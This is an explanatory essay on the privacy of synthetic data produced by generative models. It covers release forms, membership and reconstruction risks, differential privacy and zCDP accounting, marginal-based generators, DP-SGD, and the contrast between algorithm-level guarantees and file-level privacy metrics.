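# Privacy of Synthetic Data from Generative Models: Protecting the Algorithm and Protecting the Output

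## What is released when synthetic data is published?

Synthetic data are artificial records that a model generates to stand in for real ones. Ideally, according to *What is Synthetic Data?* (Ullman, 2022), a synthetic dataset has the same format as the original and much the same statistics, but every record is fake. Synthetic data are attractive because researchers want data that privacy law often stops hospitals, banks and statistical offices from sharing. According to *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026), public bodies in the US, the UK and Israel have begun to release synthetic census data, and companies sell synthetic data tools to insurers and health providers.

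Synthetic records can still reveal information about real people. Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Data*, a guide for the Royal Society, warn that synthetic data is "not automatically private", because the model is trained on real records and can reproduce some of the information in them. To limit this leakage, an organisation can protect the trained model, and with it everything the model could produce, or it can keep the model private and protect only the records it releases. The two approaches need different definitions of privacy and give guarantees of different strength. The choice between them depends first on what the organisation releases.

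### From patient records to artificial ones

Suppose a hospital has a table of 1,000 patients, one per row, with columns for age, sex, postcode, diagnosis and length of stay. University researchers would like the table, but the hospital isn't allowed to share it. Instead, the hospital trains a generative model, or generator, on the 1,000 rows. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters (its weights) until the model approximates the distribution of the real rows. The hospital then gives the generator a seed, usually a batch of random numbers, and the generator turns it into a new row. By using more seeds, the hospital can generate as many artificial patients as it wants. It can then publish the artificial rows, the model itself, or a web page that runs the model.

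Chance enters this process twice, once in training, where many methods add random noise on purpose, and again in the choice of seeds.

*Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Maddock et al., 2025) surveys the kinds of generator used for tables. One kind, the marginal-based model, uses marginals, which are counts over a few columns at a time, such as the number of patients of each sex with each diagnosis. The method selects a set of marginals, adds noise to them if privacy protection is needed, and fits a probability model to them. Whole rows drawn from this model roughly match the counts.

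The other common generative models are neural networks. A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a generator with a second network that learns to distinguish generated rows from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress a record into a short code and rebuild the record from that code. It can then produce new records from random codes. Diffusion models learn to remove noise added to real records during training, so they can turn pure noise into a plausible row. Language models treat a row as a line of text and write new rows piece by piece. Their "seed" is the prompt together with the random choices among possible next words.

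Generating synthetic data does not by itself hide the patients. Ullman gives the extreme case of a generator that fits its data so closely that it picks one of the real rows at random. If the hospital draws 1,000 rows this way from a table of 1,000 patients, each patient has a chance of 1 − (999/1000)^1000, about 63%, of appearing unaltered in the "synthetic" table. (Ullman puts the share at about 70%.) Generators used in practice are rarely this crude, but attackers have extracted training records from some of them. At the other extreme, Ullman imagines a synthetic US census that has the right columns but is useless, because all 300 million people in it are 81-year-old women at one location in rural Mississippi.

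The hospital has to settle somewhere between the two, and it faces a hard limit on how much accuracy it can keep. If a synthetic table gave meaningfully accurate answers to every question of the form "how many patients have property P?", an attacker could use those answers to reconstruct nearly all of the private data. Ullman points out that this limit applies to statistics released in any format. The hospital must therefore choose which statistics the synthetic table should preserve.

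### Four forms of release

The hospital can publish its work in four ways, which differ in how much of the process an outsider gets to see.

| Form of release | What the hospital hands over | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The trained parameters and the code to run them | Inspect every parameter, run the model on any seed and, for many kinds of model, compute how likely it is to produce a given patient's record |
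| Query access | A web page or programming interface that accepts the user's own seeds or prompts | Steer the model towards chosen cases and compare its answers |
| Unlimited random samples | As many rows as anyone asks for, from seeds that the hospital draws and hides | Estimate the model's output distribution ever more closely, without steering it |
| One fixed dataset | A single table of, say, 1,000 rows; the model and the seeds stay hidden | Study those rows |

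Someone who holds the weights can set up the other three, so any protection that still holds after the weights are published also covers the rest. But we can conclude little about whether a model is safe to publish from the fact that a table it generated is.

Security researchers usually classify attackers by their access. Cormode and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who knows the parameters, "black-box" for one who can sample from the generator and "no-box" for one who has only the published data. The term "black-box" does not distinguish query access, where the user picks the seed, from random samples, where the seed is hidden. If the generator is linear, it multiplies the seed by a table of weights. A user who submits a seed with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else gets back one column of that table, and repeating this for each position in the seed gives the whole model. A user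 who receives only rows made from hidden random seeds cannot read off the weights this way.

Recent theory therefore treats the two cases separately. *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (2025) studies a trusted party that trains a model and publishes only a fixed number of generated records. *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (2026) removes the limit on the number of records but keeps the model's parameters hidden.

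Synthetic data products now release more than they used to. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that between about 2018 and 2022, synthetic data tools mostly worked like older anonymisation methods: the vendor's software trained a model, produced one dataset to replace the sensitive one, and discarded the model. Newer products give customers access to the model itself through an interface. Customers can retrain or adapt it, draw as many datasets as they like, and request particular kinds of record, for instance to rebalance a dataset in which some group is rare. If a hospital offers this last feature, a stranger can request a dataset made up entirely of synthetic patients over 90 with an unusual diagnosis. This is closer to query access than to random sampling, even if the system still draws the remaining randomness itself.

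Organisations also publish things made from the synthetic data, such as classifiers trained on it. *SoK* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of synthetic images, includes this option and finds that whether it is better to share the classifier or the images varies by dataset.

### What can leak

The mildest-sounding leak is membership, where an outsider learns that a certain patient's record was among the 1,000. The harm depends on the dataset. If every patient in it attended an HIV clinic, membership amounts to a diagnosis. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) gives a less obvious case. An urgent care centre's records for one day may list only a handful of complaints, so a neighbour who knows that someone went there that day can narrow down what was wrong without matching a record to a name.

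In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of a record, such as age, sex and postcode, infers another part, such as the diagnosis. In reconstruction, the attacker recovers the whole record. Researchers most often test for membership, partly because the test is simple to run and partly because the more ambitious attacks tend to imply it. An attacker who can rebuild a patient's record from the model, for example, has also learned that the record was in the training data.

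Totals over large groups can still reveal information about one person. Dwork and Roth describe an attacker who knows that Mr X is in a medical database and obtains two counts, the number of people with the sickle cell trait and the number of people not named X who have it. The difference between the counts reveals whether Mr X has the trait. Marginal-based generators start from counts, so the protected versions add noise to those counts.

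Attribute inference raises a separate difficulty because some inferences about a person do not depend on that person's record. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen even if she had not taken part in the study. The harm came from a fact about the population, and the purpose of medical research is to teach such facts.

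This distinction was at issue in a 2021 dispute over the US Census Bureau's new privacy protection. Kenny and others found in a working paper that predictions of voters' ethnicity from name and address were as accurate with the protected data as with the older census data, and suggested that the protection might fall short. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that the predictor captures a relationship between surnames, places and ethnicity, and that counting its use as a breach would "define science to be a privacy attack".

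They are right about what the technique sets out to do, but Mary still pays more. Anyone who considers that a privacy harm needs a rule about how insurers may use statistics, because adding noise to the hospital's generator will not prevent it. For synthetic data, the useful comparison is between what an outsider can learn about a patient when the training data includes the patient's record and what the outsider could learn if it did not.

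### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) turns this comparison into a formula. It begins with neighbouring datasets, two datasets that differ in one person's record. For the hospital these might be the table with Mary's row and the same table without it. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

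Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the random choices inside M, so the bound describes the procedure and not any single table it produces. The formula also does not specify what M outputs. The inequality limits what the model reveals if M outputs the trained weights, but only what the table reveals if M outputs a table of 1,000 rows and hides everything else.

When δ = 0, Mary's presence can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and 2.72 at ε = 1. The same factor limits what an outsider can conclude from the output. An outsider who knows the other 999 records and starts out 50% sure that Mary's is included can end up at most 52% sure at ε = 0.1, 73% sure at ε = 1 and 99% sure at ε = 5. These are upper limits for an unusually well-informed outsider, but a large ε still guarantees little privacy.

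The term δ allows for a small failure. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) notes that this can mean a somewhat weaker guarantee in rare cases or full exposure of the secret, and that a single (ε, δ) pair doesn't show which. For example, a procedure that publishes each patient's full record with probability 1/1000 satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. With 1,000 patients, it exposes one per run on average. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues use a procedure of this type to reject what they call a "lottery" philosophy in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017), the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy. The standard advice is to set δ far below one divided by the number of people, which for the hospital means roughly 10⁻⁵ or less.

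Definitions of neighbouring datasets also differ. Under some, one dataset is obtained from the other by adding or removing a record. Under others, both have the same number of records and differ in the contents of one. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) calls these unbounded and bounded adjacency. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a procedure with guarantee ε (and δ = 0) under the add-or-remove rule has a guarantee of 2ε under the replacement rule. Two products advertised with the same ε may therefore offer different protection. The US standards institute NIST published final guidelines in March 2025 to help organisations evaluate such claims.

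The simplest way to satisfy differential privacy is to add noise to a number. Suppose a hospital wants to publish its count of patients with diabetes. One patient can change the count by at most 1, and random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough to mask that change. At ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8, however large the hospital is. This noise barely affects a count of 300 patients but obscures a count of three. Jordon and colleagues describe the same problem with outliers in general: a generator trained on wealth data must either misrepresent the very rich or risk exposing them.

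Two properties make the definition usable for generators. The first, post-processing, means that computing on the output of a DP procedure does not weaken the guarantee, as long as the computation does not use the private data again. This holds because any event involving the computed result corresponds to an event involving the original output, and the inequality already covers all such events. If the computation is random, the argument applies separately to each outcome of its random choices.

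Composition gives the combined privacy guarantee when the original data are used more than once. If one release satisfies ε₁-DP and another ε₂-DP, the two together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂)-DP, even if the organisation designs the later release after looking at the earlier one. The rule also applies across organisations. Dwork and colleagues give the example of two hospitals with overlapping patients that each publish at level ε without consulting each other; a patient of both still has a guarantee of 2ε. Sampling more rows from a generator trained with DP is post-processing and adds nothing to the total ε, but retraining the generator on the patient records is a new release whose ε must be added.

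### Rényi divergence and zCDP

Many methods for training protected generators add Gaussian noise, and the pair (ε, δ) describes Gaussian noise badly. No finite ε holds with δ = 0. What holds instead is a whole curve of pairs, and quoting one point on the curve throws the rest away. Researchers therefore often do their accounting in terms of Rényi divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions P and Q:

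D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_{x∼Q}[(P(x)/Q(x))^α].

Here P and Q are the distributions of M's output on two neighbouring datasets. The formula raises the ratio between them to the power α, a number above 1, and averages the result. A larger α gives more weight to rare outputs that are much more likely under one dataset than the other. As α goes to infinity, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is the quantity ε bounds when δ = 0. Mironov's Rényi DP bounds the divergence at one chosen α.

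Zero-concentrated DP, or zCDP, which Bun and Steinke formulated in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), covers every α at once with a single parameter: a procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if the divergence is at most ρα for all α above 1. Gaussian noise fits this form exactly. If one person can shift a statistic by at most Δ, noise with variance σ² gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). Post-processing holds as before, and under composition the values of ρ add up. To return to the more familiar parameters one picks a δ and computes

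ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

Suppose the hospital trains a new generator every year for five years, each time with ρ = 0.1 and largely on the same patients. At δ = 10⁻⁵, a single year gives ε ≈ 2.2. Adding the five values of ρ gives 0.5, which converts to ε ≈ 5.3. Converting each year's ρ to ε before adding gives ε ≈ 11.2 for the same releases, with a δ five times as large. Training a neural network with DP can take thousands of small noisy steps, each of which counts as a release, so the accounting method often determines whether the final ε is small enough to be a meaningful guarantee.

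## What does a privacy guarantee protect, the algorithm or the dataset?

A hospital that advertises synthetic patient records "with ε = 1" has not said whether the number applies to training alone or to training and sampling together, with the model's weights kept hidden. The number cannot apply to the finished rows, although phrases such as "differentially private data" suggest otherwise.

### The model, the distribution and the table

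Let D be the patient table and T the training algorithm. Training produces weights θ = T(D), which vary from run to run because of the random noise. The hospital then feeds hidden seeds to the model and gets a synthetic table Y. Before the hospital runs these steps, each possible table has a probability that depends on D. Running them produces one particular table, y, which the hospital publishes.

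An algorithm-level guarantee applies the differential privacy inequality to θ, and an output-level guarantee applies it to Y. A dataset test computes a score from y, usually by comparing y with D.

The privacy guarantee for the weights also covers the distribution of tables, because sampling is post-processing. It uses the weights and the seeds without accessing the patient records again. The same ε and δ therefore apply to Y, however many rows the hospital generates.

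Protecting the synthetic tables does not necessarily protect the model's weights. Suppose the training program fits a model to noisy counts and also copies the 1,000 patient records into a part of the weights file that the sampler never reads. The published rows are as safe as the noisy counts, but anyone who obtains the file has every patient's record. A similar gap appears in ordinary statistics. *On the Formal Privacy Guarantees of Synthetic Data* (Neunhoeffer, Latner and Drechsler) considers a program that draws numbers from a normal distribution centred on the exact mean of the private values. If the values are bounded and their spread is public, a limited number of draws satisfies zCDP with a finite ρ, although publishing the exact mean would not. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (Lin, Sekar and Fanti, 2021) also treats protecting samples as a weaker requirement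 than protecting parameters, and therefore as a possible way to get better data.

Both guarantees compare the probabilities of outcomes under two datasets, one with Mary's record and one without. A score for y implies neither guarantee, because y is a single draw under one of those datasets.

| What the hospital has | If it publishes another 1,000 rows | If the weights leak |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-level guarantee | The same ε still holds | The same ε still holds |
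| Output-level guarantee | The bound has to allow for 2,000 rows | The bound no longer applies |
| Dataset test on the first table | The new rows need a new test | The score has no bearing on the leak |

*Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* shows that in some simple models, a single privacy bound on the output holds for any number of synthetic rows, as long as the model's weights stay secret.

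### An output-level guarantee also describes a procedure

Despite its name, an output-level guarantee is a property of a procedure, just as an algorithm-level guarantee is, and not of the released rows. The procedure includes sampling as well as training, and it releases the synthetic rows but not the model. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025), which classifies ways of measuring the privacy of synthetic tables, calls differential privacy a property of the generator, added in advance. That fits the usual practice, but the definition can also apply to a program that trains a generator without any protection, samples from it and deletes it, provided that the randomness of the whole process hides each patient well enough.

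Most organisations protect the generator even when they only want to publish a table, because protecting the table directly is harder in practice. Jordon and colleagues point out that a dataset with a million records and 20 columns contains 20 million values, and that it is hard to work out how much one person can change such an output. A generator's complexity, by contrast, need only grow with the number of columns. However, a finite sample contains less information about the patients than the generator does, so the generator's guarantee can overstate what the sample reveals.

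Both kinds of guarantee assume that the outsider knows how the hospital trained the model. Differential privacy assumes that the outsider lacks only the program's random numbers, while an output-level guarantee assumes that the outsider also lacks the model's weights. *Privacy risk from synthetic data* (Raab, 2024) advises data holders not to release details of their synthesis models for now, since a sophisticated intruder could exploit them. This is a sensible precaution, but a hospital that relies on nobody learning its code has neither kind of guarantee. Jordon and colleagues add that an auditor has to know how the hospital generated the data to check it.

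### Two programs that print the same table

A smaller version of the hospital's table has ten patients and a single column that records whether each has diabetes. One program ignores the column, flips a coin ten times and prints "yes" or "no" for each flip. Another program prints the private column. The first program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of printing the private column too, and when it does, the two published tables are identical. Yet coin-flipping satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0, and copying doesn't satisfy it for any finite ε. Any test that compares the published table with the private one has the same inputs in both cases, so it must return the same score.

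Jordon and colleagues give the example of a person who asks for the average age in a dataset and receives the answer 35. The answer may come from a calculation on the records or from a program that always answers 35, and even someone with the original data cannot tell which. Jordon and colleagues conclude that there is nothing private or "unprivate" about the number 35.

In a large table, many matches are too unlikely to be a coincidence. If 600 of 1,000 synthetic rows match real patients on forty columns, the hospital can safely conclude that its generator copies real records, and it should not publish the data. But the absence of matches doesn't prove that the data protect privacy. In *What is Synthetic Data?*, Ullman imagines "fake" records made by adding ten years to each real person's age. These records may match no real ones, yet anyone who knows the rule can recover the originals by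 subtracting ten years.

How much a synthetic row reveals depends on the program that generated it. Reiter (2023), in *Synthetic Data: A Look Back and A Look Forward*, gives the example of a dataset with four yes/no columns, and so 16 possible combinations. Exactly one person has the combination (0, 0, 0, 0). If the agency draws synthetic rows in proportion to the real frequencies, that combination can appear only if someone in the data has it, so an outsider who sees it learns for certain that such a person exists. If instead there are 1,000 people and the agency first adds ten imaginary people to each combination, a synthetic table of 1,000 rows will contain on average about 9.5 rows of (0, 0, 0, 0) if the person is in the data and about 8.6 if not. An outsider who sees such a row then learns almost nothing about whether the person is in the data.

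### A protected generator can print a real record

A generator with a good privacy guarantee can still publish a row that exactly matches a real patient. Suppose each record consists of an age from 0 to 99, a sex and one of 50 diagnoses, which gives 10,000 possible combinations. A program that picks combinations at random, without using the patient data, has ε = 0. If it prints 1,000 rows, any given patient's combination has a 9.5% chance of appearing, so in a dataset of 1,000 patients, about 95 would match a printed row. None of them has lost any privacy, because the program would have printed the same rows if they had never visited the hospital. Jordon and colleagues therefore say that a synthetic record resembling a real one is not in itself a privacy violation.

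When a generator learns from the patients, ε limits how much a patient's record can raise the chance of a match. If Mary's combination would appear with probability 9.5% without her record, then at ε = 1 (and δ = 0) it can appear with probability at most 26% with it. If it would otherwise appear in one in a million tables, her record can raise this to at most 2.7 in a million. Differential privacy therefore prevents a generator from memorising rare patients while allowing chance matches with common ones.

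Ganev and De Cristofaro call the benefit to Mary plausible deniability. Even if an exact copy of her record appears, she can say that it arose by chance. They consider this especially valuable for data like the UN International Organization for Migration's published dataset on victims and perpetrators of human trafficking, where exposure could have severe consequences. The denial becomes less plausible as ε grows. At ε = 10, the one-in-a-million chance of a copy could rise to 2.2%, and a sceptical reader who sees the row would have good reason to suspect that Mary's record was in the data.

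### From fake records to guaranteed procedures

People judged the privacy of released files long before they released synthetic ones. Before publishing survey records, a statistical office traditionally removes or coarsens some values, swaps others between people or adds a little noise. Each row still belongs to a real person, so staff can count the unique rows and estimate how easily an outsider could match them to names. *Releasing Microdata* (Shlomo, 2010) describes panels of experts with the authority to approve such files. The US federal statistical system has acknowledged since 1978 that any public release based on confidential data carries some disclosure risk, according to *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023).

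In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed that agencies publish data on simulated people instead of real ones. An agency would draw new people from the list it had used for its survey, fill in their answers with a model fitted to the real responses, and publish several such datasets. Analysts could use the variation between the datasets to estimate how much uncertainty the simulation had added. According to Neunhoeffer and colleagues, Rubin seemed to think such a release was safe simply because no unit in it "is an actual unit". This argument was still about the published file, because it was based on the absence of real rows.

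Many statisticians accepted the idea that synthetic data carries little or no disclosure risk. Stef van Buuren writes in *12.3 Other applications*, a section of his online textbook on multiple imputation, that Rubin's method has "the obvious advantage of zero disclosure risk". Snoke (2026) recalls in *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?* that in the second and third decades of synthetic data, researchers worked mainly on its accuracy and rarely measured its risk, while practitioners largely relied on the records being "fake".

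The US Census Bureau ran some checks on its synthetic Longitudinal Business Database before releasing it. The database covers every US business establishment with paid employees. The underlying data come from tax files, and the law protects even the fact that a business filed taxes. Reiter reports that the Bureau and the tax authority were willing to publish the database only in synthetic form. The Bureau checked whether large synthetic employment figures came too close to the real ones, and whether businesses with the same synthetic start year had a variety of real start years. In Reiter's assessment, these checks examined one variable at a time, assumed an attacker with no outside knowledge and gave no quantitative measure of risk.

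Two developments weakened trust in synthetic records. One was the use of GANs and VAEs to generate them, which Snoke says began about ten years ago. Simple statistical models had seemed unlikely to reproduce whole records from the original data, but large neural networks could memorise them. The other was differential privacy, which computer scientists began applying to synthetic data in 2007 and 2008. Neunhoeffer and colleagues describe it as a shift of focus from the data to the mechanism that produces them. Its guarantee holds for any input, before anyone runs the mechanism, whereas most risk measures apply to one generated dataset and depend on assumptions about what an attacker knows and does.

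The newer approach has not replaced the older one. The Census Bureau used differential privacy for data products from the 2020 census. But Reiter wrote in 2023 that no differentially private method could yet produce accurate synthetic data for large surveys with complicated sampling designs. For that reason, Reiter reported, the Bureau was using ordinary model-based synthetic data to redesign the protection of the American Community Survey. *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data* (Raab, Nowok and Dibben, 2024) describes new measures of risk in the file added to synthpop, a widely used program for making synthetic tables. Snoke finds that there is still little consensus on how to measure this risk.

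### The case for judging the file

People deciding whether to release a synthetic dataset need evidence about that dataset. Raab argues that officials responsible for public data will not accept assurances about synthetic data without a practical demonstration of how it protects people. Her measures take the view of someone who has only the synthetic file and believes it is real. This could happen if the file were separated from its label. Raab's laptop was once stolen with synthetic data on it, and she could reassure the data holders only because the files were encrypted and clearly marked "Fake data".

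Suppose a neighbour knows that a 78-year-old man entered a certain hospital on 1 January 2024, finds one row in a synthetic dataset that fits, and reads off a diagnosis. The neighbour may then treat the man differently. It makes no difference to the man whether the row came from his record or from chance, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt him as much as a right one. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, also assesses the dataset. In a letter that Raab quotes, it wrote that anonymity has to be determined "for each generated dataset".

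Protecting the man's record cannot prevent this harm, because under a strong differential privacy guarantee, a row that fits him would have been almost as likely to appear if he had never been a patient. Reiter describes this as the difference between absolute risk, which agencies have traditionally assessed, and relative risk, which compares the situation with and without a person's data. Clear labels and limits on who receives the file can reduce the absolute risk, and the hospital should use them.

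Deleting risky rows from a synthetic file can weaken privacy. Synthpop can delete synthetic rows whose identifying details are unique in both the real and the synthetic data. Suppose the hospital goes further and makes the random program with 10,000 combinations skip every combination that belongs to a real patient. In a million rows, each permitted combination will appear about 100 times, and the missing combinations will be exactly those of the patients. The program's output originally revealed nothing about the patients, but it now reveals all their combinations because the deletion step used the private data. In a table of only 1,000 rows, the gaps are harder to see because most combinations are missing anyway. Jordon and colleagues warn that measures based on distance to the nearest record do not detect such "holes".

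File-level scores also don't reliably separate facts about a person from facts about the population. Raab tested a synthetic version of a Polish survey, using sex, age, region and size of town as the details an intruder might know. For 52% of the real respondents, the synthetic records with matching details all gave the same answer to a question about working abroad, and that answer was correct. But 89% of respondents had answered "no". When Raab stopped counting "no" as a disclosure, the share fell from 52% to 2.5%.

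One remedy is to compare people in the training data with people outside it. Snoke points out that this fails when the data covers a whole population, because nobody is outside it. Differential privacy avoids this problem because it compares two hypothetical runs of the program, so the hospital doesn't need to find a person whose data it never had.

Inspecting the file is still useful, because a proof of differential privacy applies to the algorithm as specified, and the software that implements it can have bugs. Ganev and De Cristofaro note that even carefully reviewed libraries have contained bugs that silently broke the guarantee. Finding many copied records in the file would reveal a serious bug, though finding none would not rule one out. Raab recommends an independent risk assessment for differentially private data too.

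### What each method treats as the "privacy subject"

Similarity-based metrics score a synthetic table by its distance from the training records. Ganev and De Cristofaro compare these metrics with differential privacy on eight criteria, including the "privacy subject", meaning the thing whose privacy the method addresses. They identify the privacy subject as the generative model for differential privacy and the synthetic data for the metrics.

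A hospital that trains a generative model with differential privacy can then generate as many tables as it likes without further privacy loss. If it uses similarity metrics instead, it has to compute new scores from the patient records for every table. These scores are themselves unprotected statistics about the patients, and Ganev and De Cristofaro report that leading vendors show them to customers. A pass-or-fail test on each table also misses the risk that grows as accurate information about the patients accumulates across releases. About half of the leading vendors nevertheless rely on similarity metrics alone.

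The comparison leaves out the distribution of released tables when the model stays hidden. This omission hardly matters for the products Ganev and De Cristofaro have in mind, or for the legal argument they build on them, because those products let customers query the model and an output-level guarantee would not cover that access. It matters more to a statistical office that publishes one file and deletes the model. If the office has to protect every weight, it may add more noise than protecting the file requires, which would give researchers less accurate data in order to protect weights that no attacker sees.

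## How does protection of the training reach the synthetic data?

Most differentially private generators get their guarantee from noise that the hospital adds during training, although some methods add it while generating the records. The hospital adds noise to counts when it trains a marginal-based model, and usually to every training step when it trains a neural network.

### Noisy counts and a graphical model

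Even five columns allow far more distinct rows than a hospital has patients. With 100 ages, two sexes, 500 postcodes, 50 diagnoses and 30 lengths of stay, there are 150 million combinations, and 1,000 patients can fill at most 1,000 of them. If the hospital added noise to the count for every combination, the noise would overwhelm the real counts. Marginal-based methods therefore count combinations of only a few columns at a time. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide written mostly by Google researchers, describes the usual procedure: select some marginals, measure them with noise, estimate a distribution that fits the measurements, and draw rows from it.

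The measuring step adds Gaussian noise to every cell of a marginal. The marginal of sex and diagnosis has 100 cells, and adding one patient changes one of them by 1, so noise with standard deviation σ uses ρ = 1/(2σ²) of the privacy budget. Suppose the hospital wants ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a total ρ of about 0.021, and divides it evenly among ten marginals. Then σ is about 15.5. The average cell in this marginal holds only ten patients, so the result is mostly noise. A hospital with 100,000 patients would add the same noise to cells that average 1,000 patients, where researchers would hardly notice it.

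Every additional marginal leaves less budget for the others, so the selection matters a great deal. It also has to be private, because the records determine which columns are related. A method called MST measures every column on its own and then adds pairs of columns that connect all the columns in a tree, preferring strongly related pairs. A later method, AIM, selects one marginal at a time and refits its model after each measurement. It gives each candidate marginal r a score:

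score(r) = w_r · (‖M_r(D) − M_r(p)‖₁ − √(2/π) · σ · n_r).

Here M_r(D) lists the real counts, M_r(p) lists the counts the current model p predicts, and n_r is the number of cells. The weight w_r reflects how much the marginal matters for researchers' planned questions. The first term in the brackets is the model's total error on the marginal, and the second is the total error that fresh noise would add on average. For the 100-cell marginal with σ = 15.5, the second term is about 1,240. With 1,000 patients, the model's error is at most 2,000, so this marginal is worth measuring only if the model's error is more than about 60% of that maximum.

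AIM draws a marginal at random, with odds that rise exponentially with the score, so one patient can change the odds only slightly. If AIM always took the highest-scoring marginal, one patient could change which one it chose. A round with selection parameter ε_t and noise σ_t adds ε_t²/8 + 1/(2σ_t²) to the running total of ρ, and AIM stops when the total reaches the budget.

Some of the noisy counts are negative, and two marginals may imply different numbers of women. The program Private-PGM looks for the distribution whose marginals are closest to the measured ones in squared distance. It stores this distribution as a graphical model, a network that links columns measured together, so it doesn't have to store 150 million probabilities. If the hospital measured age with diagnosis and diagnosis with length of stay, the model can draw a diagnosis, then separately draw an age and a length of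 stay typical of that diagnosis. The synthetic data loses any tendency for older patients to stay longer than younger ones with the same diagnosis, because the hospital never measured age and length of stay together.

### DP-SGD

A neural network usually learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the training program takes a batch of records and computes a gradient for each one, which is the direction in which the weights should move to fit that record better. It then moves the weights along the average gradient. An unusual patient can have a very large gradient and so leave a visible mark on the weights. DP-SGD changes the procedure to prevent this:

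1. Choose a batch at random, giving every patient the same chance of inclusion.
2. Compute each patient's gradient separately. If it is longer than a threshold C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size, move the weights and add the step's privacy cost to the total.

Clipping caps each patient's effect on the sum at C, just as a patient can change a count by at most 1. The noise then masks an effect of that size. The guarantee covers the weights after every step, not only the final ones.

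This is hard on small datasets, as a rough calculation shows. If all 1,000 patients took part in every step, 1,000 steps at a total of ε = 1 would need σ ≈ 155. With C = 1 and a modest network of 10,000 weights, the noise in one step would have a length of about 15,500, while the patients' clipped gradients could add up to at most 1,000. Some of the noise cancels out over many steps. Random batches help more, because an outsider doesn't know which steps used a given patient, so each step can count as much less privacy loss. Larger datasets also help, for the same reason they help with counts.

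Some methods train a neural network without DP-SGD. Cormode and colleagues describe one called GEM, which measures noisy marginals as AIM does and then trains a generator network to match them. Longer training causes no further privacy loss, because it uses only the noisy marginals and not the patients' records.

### From protected weights to protected rows

The guarantee passes from the weights to the rows by post-processing, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let T be a training algorithm that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and let g be the program that turns weights θ and seeds z into a synthetic table. Take any set S of tables and fix the seeds. Let A_z be the set of all weights θ for which g(θ, z) is in S. For neighbouring datasets D and D′,

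Pr[g(T(D), z) ∈ S] = Pr[T(D) ∈ A_z]

≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D′) ∈ A_z] + δ

= e^ε · Pr[g(T(D′), z) ∈ S] + δ.

If the seeds are random and do not depend on the patient records, averaging both sides over z gives the same inequality for the table the hospital publishes.

The proof covers tables of any size. The inequality also holds for each fixed z before any averaging, so users can choose their own seeds, even after studying the weights. Everything they do is then a computation on the weights. The hospital can therefore publish the model itself.

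The proof requires that nobody uses the patient records again after training. Generating twenty tables and publishing the one that most resembles the real data uses the records again, so it consumes more of the privacy budget even though the generator has not changed. Retraining also consumes more of the budget, unless the patients are new. If each year's generator is trained only on patients who were in no earlier training set, each patient affects only one release, and the combined ε is the largest of the yearly values instead of their sum.

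### What ε means for an attacker

Suppose an attacker examines the hospital's release and declares whether Mary was a patient. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the attacker says yes when Mary's record was in the training data, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of a yes when it was not. Saying yes is one of the events that the definition of differential privacy covers, so

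TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The same argument applied to "no" answers gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ. The table shows the lower of the two limits on the TPR, assuming δ is small enough to ignore.

| ε | Highest TPR at a 1% FPR | Highest TPR at a 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who tests the hospital's 1,000 patients and 9,000 other people at a 1% false positive rate will, on average, correctly identify at most 27 patients and mistake 90 other people for patients. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows the attacker to identify practically all the patients.

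Ponomareva and colleagues call the protection strong for ε up to 1, reasonable up to 10, and weak or absent above that. "Reasonable" is generous, given that the bound in the table allows almost any attack to succeed at ε = 8. They themselves describe ε = 10 as formally almost vacuous, and they urge organisations in this range to test their systems with real attacks. The label therefore depends on known attacks doing much worse than the bound allows.

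### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee does not cover facts about the population, such as the one that raised Mary's premiums. It also protects only what the hospital defines as one record. Our examples so far have had one row per patient, but many hospital tables have one row per stay. If the unit of privacy is the row, a patient with five stays has a guarantee of only 5ε. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ per row, that patient's ε is 5 and δ rises to about 1 in 1,200. An attacker with a 1% false positive rate could find at most 2.7% of patients with one stay, but up to 99% of patients with five.

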